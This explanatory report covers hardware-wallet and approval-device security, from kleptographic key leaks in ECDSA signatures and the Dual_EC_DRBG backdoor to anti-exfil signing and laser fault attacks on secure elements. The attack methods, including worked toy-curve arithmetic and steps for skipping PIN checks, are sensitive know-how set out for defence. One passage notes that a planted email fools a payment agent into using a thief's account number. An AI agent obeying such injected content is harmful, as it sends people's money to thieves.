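### A maker that sold weakened machines

Infineon's mistakes appear to have been honest. The best-known example of deliberate deception is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the machines designed to let them read many of the customers' messages. The CIA remained an owner until 2018, long after the Germans left in the early 1990s.

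The customers included governments with their own cryptographers, and some of them had suspicions. Several of the company's engineers also had suspicions, having noticed that the designs were weaker than necessary. According to the Washington Post, the agencies wanted weaknesses that ordinary statistical tests wouldn't detect and that would look like human error if found. A test like the one that exposed ROCA might therefore have found nothing.

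Crypto AG risked its reputation for decades and kept its customers, so buyers can't assume that a company would never take that risk. The case doesn't suggest that today's device makers are dishonest. A certificate offers limited protection against a dishonest maker, because the maker supplies the evidence and a government body issues the certificate. If a government had ordered the maker to weaken the product, a certification body in the same country would not be a fully independent check.

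If Crypto AG had published its designs, its deception would have been harder, though not impossible. Cryptographers anywhere could have compared the designs with better ones and told customers what they thought. The company would then have had to hide the weakness from every cryptographer who looked, or sell machines that differed from the published designs.

### Ledger Recover

A firmware update can change the behavior of a closed device that was trustworthy before. In May 2023 Ledger announced Recover, an optional subscription for people who worry about losing their recovery phrase. If the owner agrees, the device encrypts a copy of the secret behind the phrase, splits it into three fragments and sends each to a different company. Any two fragments can restore the secret once the owner has proved their identity.

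Many owners were furious, including some who didn't plan to subscribe. Six months earlier, Ledger had told a customer on Twitter that a firmware update could not extract the private keys from the secure element. The new update would let the device send out encrypted fragments of the secret from which it computes those keys. Ledger's support account then wrote that it had always been possible to write firmware that extracts keys, and that owners had always trusted Ledger not to do so. The company postponed the launch until October, published a description of how Recover works and promised to open more of its code.

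Ledger was right that the problem isn't specific to its products. The firmware in any ordinary wallet can use the keys, and whoever signs the updates can change the firmware. Foundation could also write an update that exported an owner's keys, but outsiders could find the new code in a published update before most owners installed it, and rebuild the release to check that nothing else had changed. Owners of Ledger devices had to trust the company's claim that fragments of the secret leave the device only with the owner's consent, because the low-level code that protects the secret is closed.

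A certificate can't settle this either, since it applies to one fixed version of a product. Ledger's outside audit of each release helps more because it covers the version the owner is about to install, though Ledger chooses the auditor. The owner could also refuse the update, but then she would miss later security fixes.

### The case for closed devices

Despite these failures, a closed device may be the better choice for many buyers. The strongest argument is that the chips with the best protection against physical attack come with secrecy agreements, as Ledger's does. Roche, who had just broken one of these chips, "strongly" encouraged people to keep using a vulnerable product rather than switch to one without a secure element. He also noted that login keys mainly protect against stolen passwords, a far more common threat than physical attacks with a probe and an oscilloscope.

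Similarly, if the bookkeeper's firm used an approval device without a secure element, a thief who stole it might be able to extract the key with cheaper equipment and less skill than EUCLEAK required. EUCLEAK is therefore a reason to check secure elements more thoroughly rather than do without them.

Defenders of closed devices also say that paid laboratories examine products more closely than volunteers do, which is often true. Critics see only the laboratories' failures, because when a laboratory finds a flaw before a product goes on sale, the maker fixes it and the public never hears about it. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the 80 evaluations that missed EUCLEAK with those that caught other flaws.

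But the same secrecy prevents laboratories from proving how good they are. A maker can also publish its design and pay for an evaluation, so it doesn't have to choose between laboratories and volunteers. The outsiders who found ROCA and EUCLEAK were university researchers and a professional testing firm, and they had much less information than the laboratories. Roche needed two years partly because he had to reconstruct an algorithm that Infineon's programmers could have quickly shown him.

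Nemec and colleagues add that certification rules reward secrecy. A laboratory scores how difficult an attack would be, and a product earns extra points if its implementation is hard for attackers to obtain. The rule makes some sense, because an attacker who has to reconstruct the code needs more time. But a secret can leak during the ten years a chip is in use, and the certificate's score won't change if it does.

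Finally, makers of closed devices employ people to attack their own products. Ledger (2026) describes how its security laboratory, the Donjon, simulates how firmware behaves when an attacker disturbs it, measures the signals that chips give off, and fires lasers and electromagnetic pulses at the chips to try to make them skip a security check. The Donjon has published many of its tools, and Ledger pays outsiders who report flaws. The laboratory has also found weaknesses in other companies' products, including Tangem's closed card.

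An in-house team like this is an advantage that small open-source companies can rarely afford. It has also helped outsiders, since Roche used a circuit board designed by the Donjon to study the Feitian card. But its tests of Ledger's closed code can't reassure a buyer who distrusts Ledger, because Ledger pays the team and decides which results to publish.

### Reading compiled programs with AI

Closed code is harder to audit mainly because machine code takes a lot of work to read. A compiled program normally lacks the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose. Where the source might contain a function called "show_account_number", an analyst sees a numbered address and a list of instructions. Decompilers turn the instructions back into something like source code, but a person still has to work out what each piece is for.

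Language models are well suited to that work. In March 2025 a programmer known as LaurieWired released GhidraMCP, which lets a model operate Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency. The model can trace a value through the program, suggest names for the functions that handle the value and explain what they seem to do. By late 2026, AI agents could do this work for hours and write small programs to test their guesses.

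AI agents narrow the gap between open and closed code, probably by a lot, because human labor was most of the cost of inspecting closed code. An outsider could have an agent compare each closed update with the previous version and report what changed. If such agents had existed in 2023, they might have found new code for exporting a wallet's secret even if the maker hadn't announced it, provided they could get a readable copy of the firmware.

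A model can still read published source more easily than machine code, and the source comes with comments and a history of changes that help show what the programmers intended. Someone can test a reported flaw on the device, but a model's conclusion that closed code is sound is only as reliable as its reconstruction of the program.

AI also can't read a program that nobody can get out of the chip. For an approval device, what it can examine depends on where the code is:

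| Part of a closed device | Can an outsider give it to an AI model? |
|---|---|
| Application on the laptop or phone | Yes, by downloading it |
| Firmware distributed as an ordinary file | Yes |
| Firmware that only the device can decrypt | Only if someone extracts it or the decryption key |
| Permanent code inside the secure element | Only after a successful attack on the chip |
| The chip's circuits | No; someone has to photograph them under a microscope first |

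ROCA and EUCLEAK both came from faulty code inside the secure element. Nemec's team never had a compiled program to work from, so a better decompiler would not have helped them.

AI could still help people who study such chips from the outside. A model could design statistical tests for a million exported keys. It could also help an analyst interpret electromagnetic recordings like Roche's, and so shorten work that took him two years. But researchers would have to collect those keys and recordings from a real device, and a dishonest maker could design a weakness that leaves no visible pattern in either.

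## Secret channels in signatures, and protections that need no inspection

A dishonest maker could build a device whose signatures reveal the signing key to the maker and look random to everyone else. Cryptographers have a defense that works even on a closed device. A firm can also arrange its approvals so that no single maker can steal its money.

### How a signature can give away the key

EUCLEAK worked because anyone who learns *k*, the new secret number generated for each ECDSA signature, can compute the private key. The device reveals only *R* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve (a set of points with a rule for adding them) and *kG* means *G* added to itself *k* times. A computer can calculate *R* from *k* almost instantly, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover *k* from *R* on a curve of realistic size.

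A toy curve shows the arithmetic. Take *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 with remainders after division by 17, and *G* = (5, 1). The multiples of *G* repeat after 19 steps, so all calculations with *k* and the keys use remainders after division by 19. Suppose the private key *d* is 7 and the message's digest *h* is 5. If the device picks *k* = 10, then *R* is (7, 11), and the first half of the signature, *r*, is its first coordinate, 7. The inverse of 10 is 2, because 10 × 2 = 20 leaves a remainder of 1. The second half is therefore

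*s* = 2 × (5 + 7 × 7) = 108, which leaves 13.

An honest device would have picked 10 unpredictably. A dishonest one could get 10 by hashing the message together with a secret number that the maker put into every device. When the maker sees the signature (7, 13), it repeats the hash, gets 10 and computes

*d* = 7⁻¹ × (10 × 13 − 5) = 11 × 125 = 1,375, which leaves 7.

To anyone without the maker's secret, the values of *k* look random. A laboratory could run every known statistical test on a million signatures from such a device and find nothing wrong. Poelstra (2023), research director of the Bitcoin company Blockstream, said in the talk *Anti-exfiltration* that owners likewise cannot verify that their device's randomness is genuine.

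In the 1990s the cryptographers Young and Yung founded the study of such attacks and called it kleptography. They showed that a sealed device can match its public specification, produce output that nobody can tell from an honest device's, and still leak its keys to the maker. In their designs, only the maker can read the leak, because the device contains only the maker's public key and reading the leak takes the matching private key, which the maker keeps. Someone who took one device apart could prove the maker's dishonesty but couldn't use the leak to steal other owners' keys.

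The maker still has to see the signatures. If the bookkeeper pays the $4,800 in USDT, her signature appears on a public blockchain. If she pays through a bank, the maker needs an accomplice at the payment service or malware on her laptop.

Older versions of the attack were slow. According to *Anti-klepto explained*, by the Swiss hardware wallet maker BitBox, the device had to try many values of *k* to hide a few bytes in each signature, so stealing the whole recovery phrase could take a few dozen signatures. In 2024 a demonstration called Dark Skippy cut the number of signatures to as few as two. Bitcoin Optech (2024) pointed out that the attack works even on devices that never connect to a computer and pass their signatures along as QR codes or on memory cards. The attack requires corrupted firmware or a corrupted chip, so outsiders who rebuild published firmware could find the malicious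 code unless it was in the chip.

Owners who can't inspect their devices can still test them by comparing signatures. Many devices compute *k* from the private key and the message by a public rule, so the same key and message always give the same signature. An owner can load her recovery phrase into a second device from another maker, sign the same message on both and check that the signatures match. She has to do this before releasing each signature, because a malicious device could produce correct signatures for a year before leaking anything. She also then has two devices from which a thief could extract the key. Bitcoin Optech's topic page *Exfiltration-resistant signing* lists a 2026 proposal, BIP461, for using deterministic signing to detect such leaks.

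### A backdoor in a published standard

Publishing an algorithm doesn't rule out a backdoor of this kind. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Its published algorithm used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. The standard gave their coordinates but no explanation of how they were chosen.

The generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs most of the first coordinate of *sQ*, then replaces *s* with the first coordinate of *sP*. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, described what would happen if whoever chose the points had made *P* = *eQ* and kept the number *e*. That person could reconstruct *sQ* from an output, after guessing the 16 bits the generator leaves out, and multiply it by *e*:

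*e* × *sQ* = *s* × *eQ* = *sP*

The first coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret number, so the person could predict all its later output. A device that took its *k* from this generator would expose its private key.

Shumow and Ferguson couldn't show that anyone had *e*, because computing it from *P* and *Q* is as hard as computing a private key from a public one. The US National Security Agency had promoted the generator, and in 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency had planted a backdoor in it. NIST then advised against using it and later withdrew it. By that time the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its products. In 2015 researchers found that someone had replaced *Q* in firewalls made by Juniper Networks, apparently to take over the same kind of backdoor.

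Publication helped, since critics could warn about the generator within about a year. But they could only say that a backdoor was possible, and products kept using the generator for years. The designers could have prevented the suspicion by deriving *Q* from a hash of an ordinary phrase, so that nobody could have known *e*. A reviewer of an approval device's cryptography should therefore check where every constant came from, as well as whether the code follows the standard.

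### Letting the laptop randomize the signature

A device can't hide anything in *k* if it doesn't control *k*. Bitcoin Optech (2024), in a later issue, traced the earliest known description of a protocol based on this idea to a 2014 post by the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell. Blockstream calls the protocol anti-exfil and BitBox calls it anti-klepto. libwally's *Anti-Exfil Protocol*, documentation for a library that wallet programmers use, sets out the exchange between the computer and the device:

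1. The computer picks a random number *t* and sends the device a hash of it. The hash commits the computer to *t* without revealing it.

2. The device computes a secret number *k*₀ from its private key, the message and that hash. It sends back *R*₀ = *k*₀*G*, which commits the device to *k*₀.

3. The computer reveals *t*, and the device checks it against the hash.

4. The device signs with *k* = *k*₀ + *H*(*R*₀, *t*), where *H* is a hash function.

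5. The computer checks that the signature's *R* equals *R*₀ + *H*(*R*₀, *t*)*G*.

The computer can make this check without learning *k*₀ or *k*, because multiplying *G* by a sum gives the same point as multiplying it by each part and adding the results.

In the toy example, suppose the dishonest device again picks 10, so it sends *R*₀ = (7, 11). The computer then reveals *t*, and the hash of *R*₀ and *t* is 8. The device must now sign with *k* = 10 + 8 = 18, which gives *R* = (5, 16) and the signature (5, 17). The computer adds 8*G*, which is (13, 7), to (7, 11) and also gets (5, 16), so it accepts the signature. The maker still assumes *k* is 10 and computes 5⁻¹ × (10 × 17 − 5), which gives 14 instead of the real key, 7. If the device ignores *t* and signs with 10 anyway, its signature begins with 7 instead of 5, and the computer does not send it on.

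The maker could try all 19 possibilities, but a real curve has about 2²⁵⁶, which is too many to try. Blockstream's *Anti-Exfil* explains that the computer must also delete *t* afterwards, because anyone who knew it could undo the randomization.

The payment service receives an ordinary signature, so it doesn't have to change anything. Someone does have to trust the program on the computer, but that takes much less trust than a sealed chip does, because outsiders can read and rebuild the program. They can also write their own, so the owner doesn't have to use software from the device's maker. BitBox's app performs the check for the BitBox02, but BitBox says other programs can do the same.

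Few devices offer this protection. BitBox's undated *How almost all hardware wallets can steal your seed* names only the BitBox02 and Blockstream's Jade. Bitcoin developers drafted a common standard for it in 2026. More makers may add the protection once they can follow a standard instead of a competitor's code.

### Why the computer has to commit first

The protocol is unsafe without the opening hash. If the computer sent *t* itself at the start, the device could try one *k*₀ after another until the final *k* contained the bits to be leaked.

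If the computer instead waited for *R*₀ and then chose *t* freely, malware on the laptop could steal the key from an honest device. It would ask for a signature, report an error, and ask the bookkeeper to approve the same payment again with a different *t*. The device would use the same *k*₀ both times, since neither the key nor the message has changed. Say the two hashes are 8 and 3. The toy device produces (5, 17) the first time and (16, 9) the second. ECDSA signatures satisfy *sk* = *h* + *rd*, so the malware has

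17 × (*k*₀ + 8) = 5 + 5*d*

9 × (*k*₀ + 3) = 5 + 16*d*

with remainders after division by 19. These are two equations with two unknowns, and they give *k*₀ = 10 and *d* = 7. When the device mixes the computer's commitment into *k*₀, a different *t* produces a different *k*₀, and the malware has three unknowns instead of two.

The full exchange is awkward for devices that communicate by QR code, because the owner has to hold the device up to the camera several times. *Non interactive anti-exfil (airgap compatible)* (2024) proposes a version with a single round trip. The device sees the computer's random value before it commits to anything, so it can still search for a *k*₀ that hides data in the signature. Each hidden bit doubles the work, so hiding ten bits in a signature would take about a thousand tries. This version is much better than no protection, but a patient maker could still get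 the key eventually.

### What the protocol doesn't stop

Even with the full exchange, a device can leak a secret by refusing to sign. Once it has *t*, it can compute the signature and report a fault if the result doesn't carry the bits it is meant to leak. It gets another try if the computer starts again with a new *t*. Each leaked bit takes one refusal on average, so a 128-bit secret would take about 128. According to libwally's documentation, a plausible attack needs more than 100 refusals, and programmers should retry with the same *t* and check that the device proposes the same *R*₀, so that refusing can't change the signature. If the device never signs with those values, the program should warn the owner, who should consider switching to another maker after about 20 failures in total. Failures on earlier devices still count if the owner keeps the same keys.

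ECDSA leaves one more bit of freedom, because a signature stays valid if −*s* replaces *s*. The computer can remove that bit by always sending the smaller of the two values.

Weak key generation is a more serious gap. If the maker can guess the private key, randomizing the device's signatures doesn't help, however well it is done. In *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants*, Zetter (2026) reported on two older Trezor wallets examined by the hardware hacker Joe Grand. Somebody had replaced the main chip in each so that the wallet gave its owner one of about a dozen recovery phrases the attackers already knew. In its reply to Grand, Trezor noted that one of the wallets also contained a memory card with genuine firmware to satisfy the integrity check.

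The same idea can protect key generation. *True2F* (2018), a design for login keys, has the computer and the device create each key together. The device contributes a secret, the computer contributes randomness, and the computer can check, without learning the private key, that the device used both. A login took 57 milliseconds instead of 23, a difference too small for users to notice. *True2F* says the approach also suits hardware wallets. The owner then has to back up a master secret, and the computer has to be uncompromised during setup.

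All these protections assume that the thief doesn't control both the device and the computer. If the thief does, the device can send its key over the cable, and the computer will approve any signature. The protections also cover only the signature, so a Ledger with one of the screen-reading implants would leak its recovery phrase while still producing signatures with no hidden data.

### Approval on devices from two makers

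A firm can limit the damage from any leak by having the payment service require two signatures on the same message, from devices by different makers. A maker that steals its own device's key then has only one of the two keys it needs.

If each device has a 1% chance of being compromised and the two failures are independent, the chance that a thief controls both is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, a hundredth of the risk with one device. But the firm can't make payments if either device breaks. Requiring any two of three devices lets it keep making payments when one breaks, and the chance that a thief controls at least two is still only about 0.03%.

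But failures often share a cause. Suppose a tenth of each device's 1% risk comes from something that would compromise both, such as a flaw in a common chip. The chance that both fail is then about 0.1% from the shared cause and 0.008% from coincidence, so adding the second device reduces the risk about ninefold instead of a hundredfold. If half of the risk is shared, the second device only halves it. These percentages are invented, but when the risks are small, even a modest shared cause accounts for nearly all of the remaining danger.

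Devices from different makers can be compromised through the same shop. CryptoBilis, the reseller behind Ledger's confirmed thefts, also sold Trezors. *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant* (Markovic, 2026) described an Indonesian customer who bought a Safe 5 there and found an extra circuit board behind its screen. *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported three such devices by early December. A careful firm that bought one Ledger and one Trezor from CryptoBilis could have lost both keys to the same gang. Ordering each device directly from its maker would have been safer. As of 30 November, Ledger had no confirmed case involving its own website, though it had found tampered devices outside Southeast Asia.

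Chips and libraries are harder to keep independent. Many companies, for example, used Infineon's flawed ECDSA code in their products. STMicroelectronics makes both Ledger's secure element and the main processor in the Trezor Safe 7. They are different chips, so a flaw in one needn't affect the other, but a government that could put pressure on STMicroelectronics might be able to compromise both. Buyers can check for shared suppliers and code only if device makers say which chips and libraries they use, so even a firm that relies on two closed devices needs some openness.

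Both devices may also receive the same false information. Bybit required at least three signatures, but all the signers used the same altered website. Two uncompromised devices will both show the bookkeeper the thief's account number, and if she checks it against the planted email, she will approve the payment on both.

### Three chips in one device

Trezor applies a similar idea inside the Safe 7. Each of the device's three chips holds one of three secrets that protect the PIN. Trezor says a thief would have to extract all three and then guess the PIN to reach the wallet backup. TROPIC01, the partly open secure element, erases its secret after ten wrong PINs. The chips come from different manufacturers in different countries, so a single flaw is less likely to affect them all.

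If a thief had an independent 10% chance of breaking each of the three chips, the chance of breaking all three would be 0.1%. A laser attack on TROPIC01 has already shown that a well-equipped laboratory can extract its secret, so the chance would rise to 1% for a thief with that equipment. A thief with all three secrets could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs without triggering the erasure, so a longer PIN is worth using.

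This is a good defense against theft, but Trezor goes too far when it says it designed the device "to not trust any chip or vendor". The secrets have to come together somewhere before the device can sign. Atlas21's *Vulnerability discovered in Trezor Safe devices by Ledger team* (2025) reported that Ledger's researchers found cryptographic operations still running on the main processor in two earlier models, the Safe 3 and Safe 5. The Safe 7 presumably works the same way, since Trezor says TROPIC01 never has access to the PIN or the wallet backup. Once the bookkeeper has unlocked the device, a malicious main processor would have the keys, and the other two chips could not prevent this.

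The Safe 7 also combines randomness from all three chips and the connected computer when it creates a wallet. If the device mixes the sources properly, one good source is enough to make the result unpredictable. But the owner has to trust the mixing program, and Coldcard's firmware contained a good hardware generator but never used it to create recovery phrases.

### When the screen lies

Each protection deals with some kinds of dishonesty and has no effect on others.

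| What the dishonest device does | Leak-resistant signing | A second device from another maker |
|---|---|---|
| Hides its key in *k* | Prevents it, if the computer is honest | The thief gets one key of two |
| Creates a key the maker can guess | No effect; creating the key jointly prevents it | The thief gets one key of two |
| Sends its key out by radio | No effect | The thief gets one key of two |
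| Shows one account number and signs another | No effect | The second screen shows the real number |

The last row matters most for an approval device. Suppose the planted email has fooled the agent, so the request contains the thief's account number. A dishonest device displays the supplier's number instead, the bookkeeper presses "confirm", and the device signs the request as it received it. The laptop checks *R* and finds that the device chose *k* correctly. The signature is valid for the message, so the payment service pays the thief. No key has leaked, and no calculation on the signature can reveal what the screen displayed. Large thefts don't always involve a stolen key either. CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) reports a lawyer's suspicion that the thieves who robbed the exchange Binance in October had hijacked the system that tells the vault to release money.

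A second device would show the thief's number, but only if the bookkeeper reads both screens. She may skip the second because she has just checked the number on the first, so the firm would do better to give the second device to someone else. A cheaper alternative is for the payment service to send the account number to a colleague's phone and wait an hour before paying a new account. A phone is less secure, but the maker that rigged the bookkeeper's device is unlikely to have rigged the phone too.

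A firm that can't arrange a second screen needs someone to inspect the first one. With leak-resistant signing and jointly created keys, the inspectors could skip the code and circuits that choose *k* and concentrate on everything between the signed data and the display. On most devices that still includes the kernel, the display service, the main processor and the screen's controller chip.

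## Whether publishing a design helps attackers or defenders

If a maker publishes the code that displays the data being signed, both honest reviewers and thieves can look for a mistake that would make the screen show something other than what the device signs. The help this gives thieves is one of Guillemet's reasons for doubting that openness makes devices safer. Defenders of openness often reply with Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

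### What Kerckhoffs asked for

In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, in Petitcolas's translation (*Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, 2023), is that the system "must not require secrecy" and that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

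Petitcolas concludes that any secret can leak, so a system should have few secrets and its users should be able to replace them easily. The bookkeeper with the $4,800 invoice can create a new signing key in minutes. If her device's security depended on a secret chip layout and the layout leaked, the maker would have to replace every device it had sold.

Kerckhoffs asked designers to assume that the enemy already has the design. People often cite him as a reason to publish, but a maker can follow his principle and still keep its code private. Its device would then stay secure if the code leaked, and until that happened an attacker would have extra work to do. A published design can also violate the principle. For example, if every unit of an open device relied on the same hidden password, anyone who learned that password could defeat them all.

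Kerckhoffs's principle also assumes that the enemy doesn't have the key. Someone who steals an approval device has the key locked inside a chip, and keeping the layout secret may delay them by weeks in extracting it. The principle gives no way to weigh that delay against the flaws that outside readers might have found if the design had been published.

### Anderson's equivalence result

In his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, showed that under certain assumptions, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally.

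The argument starts with how testing improves a program. Suppose testing exposes a particular flaw at a rate of *r* per hour, so that a flaw with *r* = 1/1,000 takes 1,000 hours to find on average. After *t* hours of testing, the chance that the flaw remains is exp(−*rt*), where exp is the exponential function. If it remains, it causes failures at the rate *r*, so on average the flaw adds *r* × exp(−*rt*) to the program's failure rate.

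To add up these contributions, one has to know how many flaws of each kind there are. In the appendix to a later paper, Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, argues that in a large program their density is about *K*/*r*. This means that there are roughly as many flaws that take 100 to 1,000 hours to find as flaws that take 1,000 to 10,000. The total failure rate *E* is then an integral over all values of *r* from zero upward:

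*E* = ∫ *r* × (*K*/*r*) × exp(−*rt*) d*r* = *K* ∫ exp(−*rt*) d*r* = *K*/*t*

Rare flaws each do less harm, but there are more of them, and the two effects cancel. The failure rate is a constant *K* divided by the testing time, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the testing therefore halves the failure rate. This slow progress matches engineers' long experience that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures.

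Now suppose the maker withholds the code, which makes every flaw *L* times harder to find for everyone. Anderson cites an estimate that *L* is between 3 and 5 for mature software. Anyone who searches for a flaw now finds it at the rate *r*/*L* instead of *r*, so the rate at which attackers succeed is

*E* = ∫ (*r*/*L*) × (*K*/*r*) × exp(−*rt*/*L*) d*r* = (*K*/*L*) × (*L*/*t*) = *K*/*t*

The defenders have removed fewer flaws, but the attackers need longer to find each of those that remain.

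The table shows the results for *K* = 1, *L* = 4 and 10,000 hours of friendly testing. The last row describes a closed device whose testers, unlike the attackers, can read the code.

| Who can read the code | Friendly testing, converted to hours with the code | Hours an attacker needs to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nobody who tests or attacks it | 2,500 | 10,000 |
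| Only the maker's testers | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The last row is the best argument for closed devices, since makers and licensed laboratories do see the code. Anderson replies that outsiders soon do so much more testing than insiders that the insiders' advantage hardly matters. That depends on how much testing each group does. If insiders spend *a* hours with the code and friendly outsiders spend *b* hours, an attacker needs (*a* + *b*)/*K* hours to find a flaw in the open device and (*La* + *b*)/*K* in the closed one. With *a* = 10,000, *b* = 1,000,000 and *L* = 4, *a* + *b* is 1,010,000 and *La* + *b* is 1,040,000, so the attacker needs only about 3% more time for the closed device.

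A little-known approval device gets far fewer than a million hours of testing. With 10,000 hours of inside testing and *L* = 4, publishing the code makes attacks harder only if it brings in more than 30,000 additional hours of friendly work. If it brings in none, publishing only makes attacks easier. This calculation covers only honest mistakes. If the maker has planted a backdoor, insiders won't remove it however long they test, so outsiders are the only defenders.

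### What tips the balance

Anderson compared his result to a theorem that under ideal conditions, every sensible type of auction raises the same amount of money. Real auctions of mobile phone frequencies raised very different amounts in different countries because conditions weren't ideal. The equivalence of open and closed systems likewise assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that the maker fixes each one immediately. Each of these assumptions can fail for an approval device.

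Fixes are often slow. A study from the 1980s found that IBM repaired faults in its mainframe software only after the eighth report. Many customers also put off installing updates because an update can break something else. If a friendly researcher publishes a flaw during these delays, attackers can use it against everyone who hasn't updated.

A flaw in permanent code or in a chip's circuits is worse because no update can fix it. Friendly testing after the sale may improve the next model, but it does not strengthen the devices people already own. For these parts, friendly testing therefore helps mostly before manufacture, and a maker that wants outsiders' help should publish the design while it can still change it.

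Large programs favor attackers, who need only one flaw. Anderson gives the example of a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who work for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that they have already removed the attacker's flaw is about one in a thousand. But careful readers may be able to find nearly every flaw in a kernel of 9,000 lines, so publishing a small program is more likely to help defenders than publishing a large one.

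Flaws can also be related, so finding one leads to others. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to the special processors that protect cash machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks on them in late 2000, more attacks soon followed and made the technology largely ineffective. Obscurity had protected these processors, but it had also let similar mistakes pile up.

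Whether publishing a design helps attackers or defenders depends partly on who examines it and how hard they try. Anderson thinks evaluators paid by the maker are often much worse at finding flaws than competitors or students seeking glory. When Sky encrypted the television channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany, who couldn't subscribe legally, put considerable effort into breaking the encryption. Volunteers, however, tend to fix what annoys them, and a smart card driver annoys few people, whereas an enemy government could study it for as long as it liked.

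Openness may also change how makers behave. Programmers may take more care if they know strangers will read their work, which would lower *K*. Anderson's team had repeatedly seen makers of security products keep quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act. He also pointed out that a smart card combines parts from many companies, and that secret designs make it easier for them to blame each other when the card fails.

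AI models that search for flaws speed up both attackers and defenders. If they make everyone a hundred times faster, a maker that uses them thoroughly before release is no worse off. But a maker that published its code years ago and hasn't searched it again faces much faster attackers while relying on its old testing. This risk is the strongest part of Guillemet's warning about AI. The same models reduce *L* for closed firmware that anyone can download, but not for code that nobody can extract from a chip.

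### Making a chip skip a check

Secrecy should help most against physical attacks, because the attacker has to experiment on real chips and may destroy many of them. One such attack is fault injection, in which the attacker disturbs a running chip to cause an error they can exploit.

Suppose an approval device compares a typed PIN with the correct one and jumps to a refusal if they differ. If a disturbance makes the processor skip that jump, the device continues as if the PIN were correct. The program contains no mistake, so someone who read it, or proved it correct, might not notice a problem.

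Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* describes several ways to cause such a fault. An attacker can briefly change the supply voltage, send false signals on the processor's clock line, or fire an electromagnetic pulse at the chip. An infrared laser is more precise and can disturb a few transistors through the back of the chip, but the attacker usually has to open the package first to expose the silicon.

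Chip designers add sensors that detect light or unusual voltages. Programmers can check an important condition twice, which forces an attacker to cause two faults, each at the right moment. They can also store "yes" and "no" as long, very different numbers instead of 1 and 0, so that a disturbed value probably matches neither. Published code mainly helps an attacker choose which decision to disturb. The attacker still has to find the right place on the chip and the right moment.

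Tom's Hardware reported that the best commercial laser stations cost up to $150,000 and workable ones as little as $10,000, and that two hackers were preparing to publish plans for a $500 version.

### The open chip

In 2026 Ledger's security laboratory, the Donjon, published laser attacks on a closed card and on TROPIC01, the partly open secure element in the Trezor Safe 7. The chip's maker, Tropic Square, had sent the Donjon samples for an independent audit, which began on 23 December 2025.

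Before TROPIC01 accepts new firmware, it checks the maker's signature. A helper processor does the calculation, using permanent code that Tropic Square has published. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* explains that the researchers read this code and saw that it made the final comparison only once. Elsewhere in the published code, a similar comparison appeared twice, with a comment that this was to prevent fault injection, which suggested to the researchers that they could attack the single comparison.

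A friendly reader could have noticed the same thing. If someone had reported it before manufacture made the chips' code permanent, Tropic Square could have added a second comparison to the code.

The published code didn't show where to aim the laser, so the researchers found out by experiment. Tropic Square's samples helped because the researchers could switch off the laser detectors while learning how the chip behaved. They first got the chip to accept firmware with an invalid signature on 26 January 2026, about five weeks after they started. The attack also worked on a fresh sample with its detectors on. To run their own firmware, they had to cause one fault when loading it and another when the chip started, which together took about an hour on average.

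The tested design was only partly open, since the laser detectors and the main processor's boot code were both closed. Tropic Square's *Potential Bypass of Firmware Verification by Laser Fault Injection* (2026) attributes the bypass to both the detectors' failure and the weak check in the boot code, so a secret part of the defense failed along with a public one.

The chip also has a separate store for especially sensitive secrets, which the Safe 7 uses to protect its PIN. The Donjon's researchers tried for a month to break into it from their own firmware, failed, and concluded that the hardware itself blocked access. Tropic Square's engineers then looked and found a way in. They told the Donjon only that a way existed, and after that, its researchers found one too.

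The insiders' detailed knowledge of the design evidently helped them a lot. But even partial disclosure can help attackers, since the outsiders succeeded on their second attempt after learning only that success was possible. Tropic Square gave everyone the same hint when it announced the weakness on 3 June, with repaired chips not due until the end of the year. If it had kept quiet, though, companies that use the chip would have kept relying on a store that it knew was breakable.

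Tropic Square plans to publish the details of the attack in the spring of 2027. Its chief executive, Ladislav Veselý, says in the company's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) that hiding flaws only creates a false sense of security. Withholding the details to protect owners is consistent with that view, but for most of a year outsiders can't judge how hard the attack is.

### The closed card

Tangem's card runs closed firmware on a Samsung chip certified at EAL6+, and Samsung doesn't publish the chip's documentation. But Tangem's phone app is open source, and Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* calls the app's list of card commands "a useful map".

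Tangem sells its cards in linked sets, and an owner who forgets the password can set a new one by using two cards together. The researchers reasoned that the firmware must check whether this recovery has taken place. If they could make that check fail, one card would accept a new password without the old password or a second card.

The researchers couldn't read the code to find the check, so they recorded the chip's electromagnetic signals during a permitted reset and a forbidden one, and looked for where the two recordings began to differ. Then they had to search the chip for the right spot to aim the laser. The chip seemed to detect many of the laser pulses, and some cards stopped working permanently after roughly 256 detections. The researchers had to find a way to make each card last longer before they could continue.

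After narrowing down the search, they reset the first password in about an hour. They repeated the attack on two more cards in about two hours each, including preparation. Switching off the recovery feature made no difference, because the firmware still contained the check. Someone who resets the password can spend everything the card controls.

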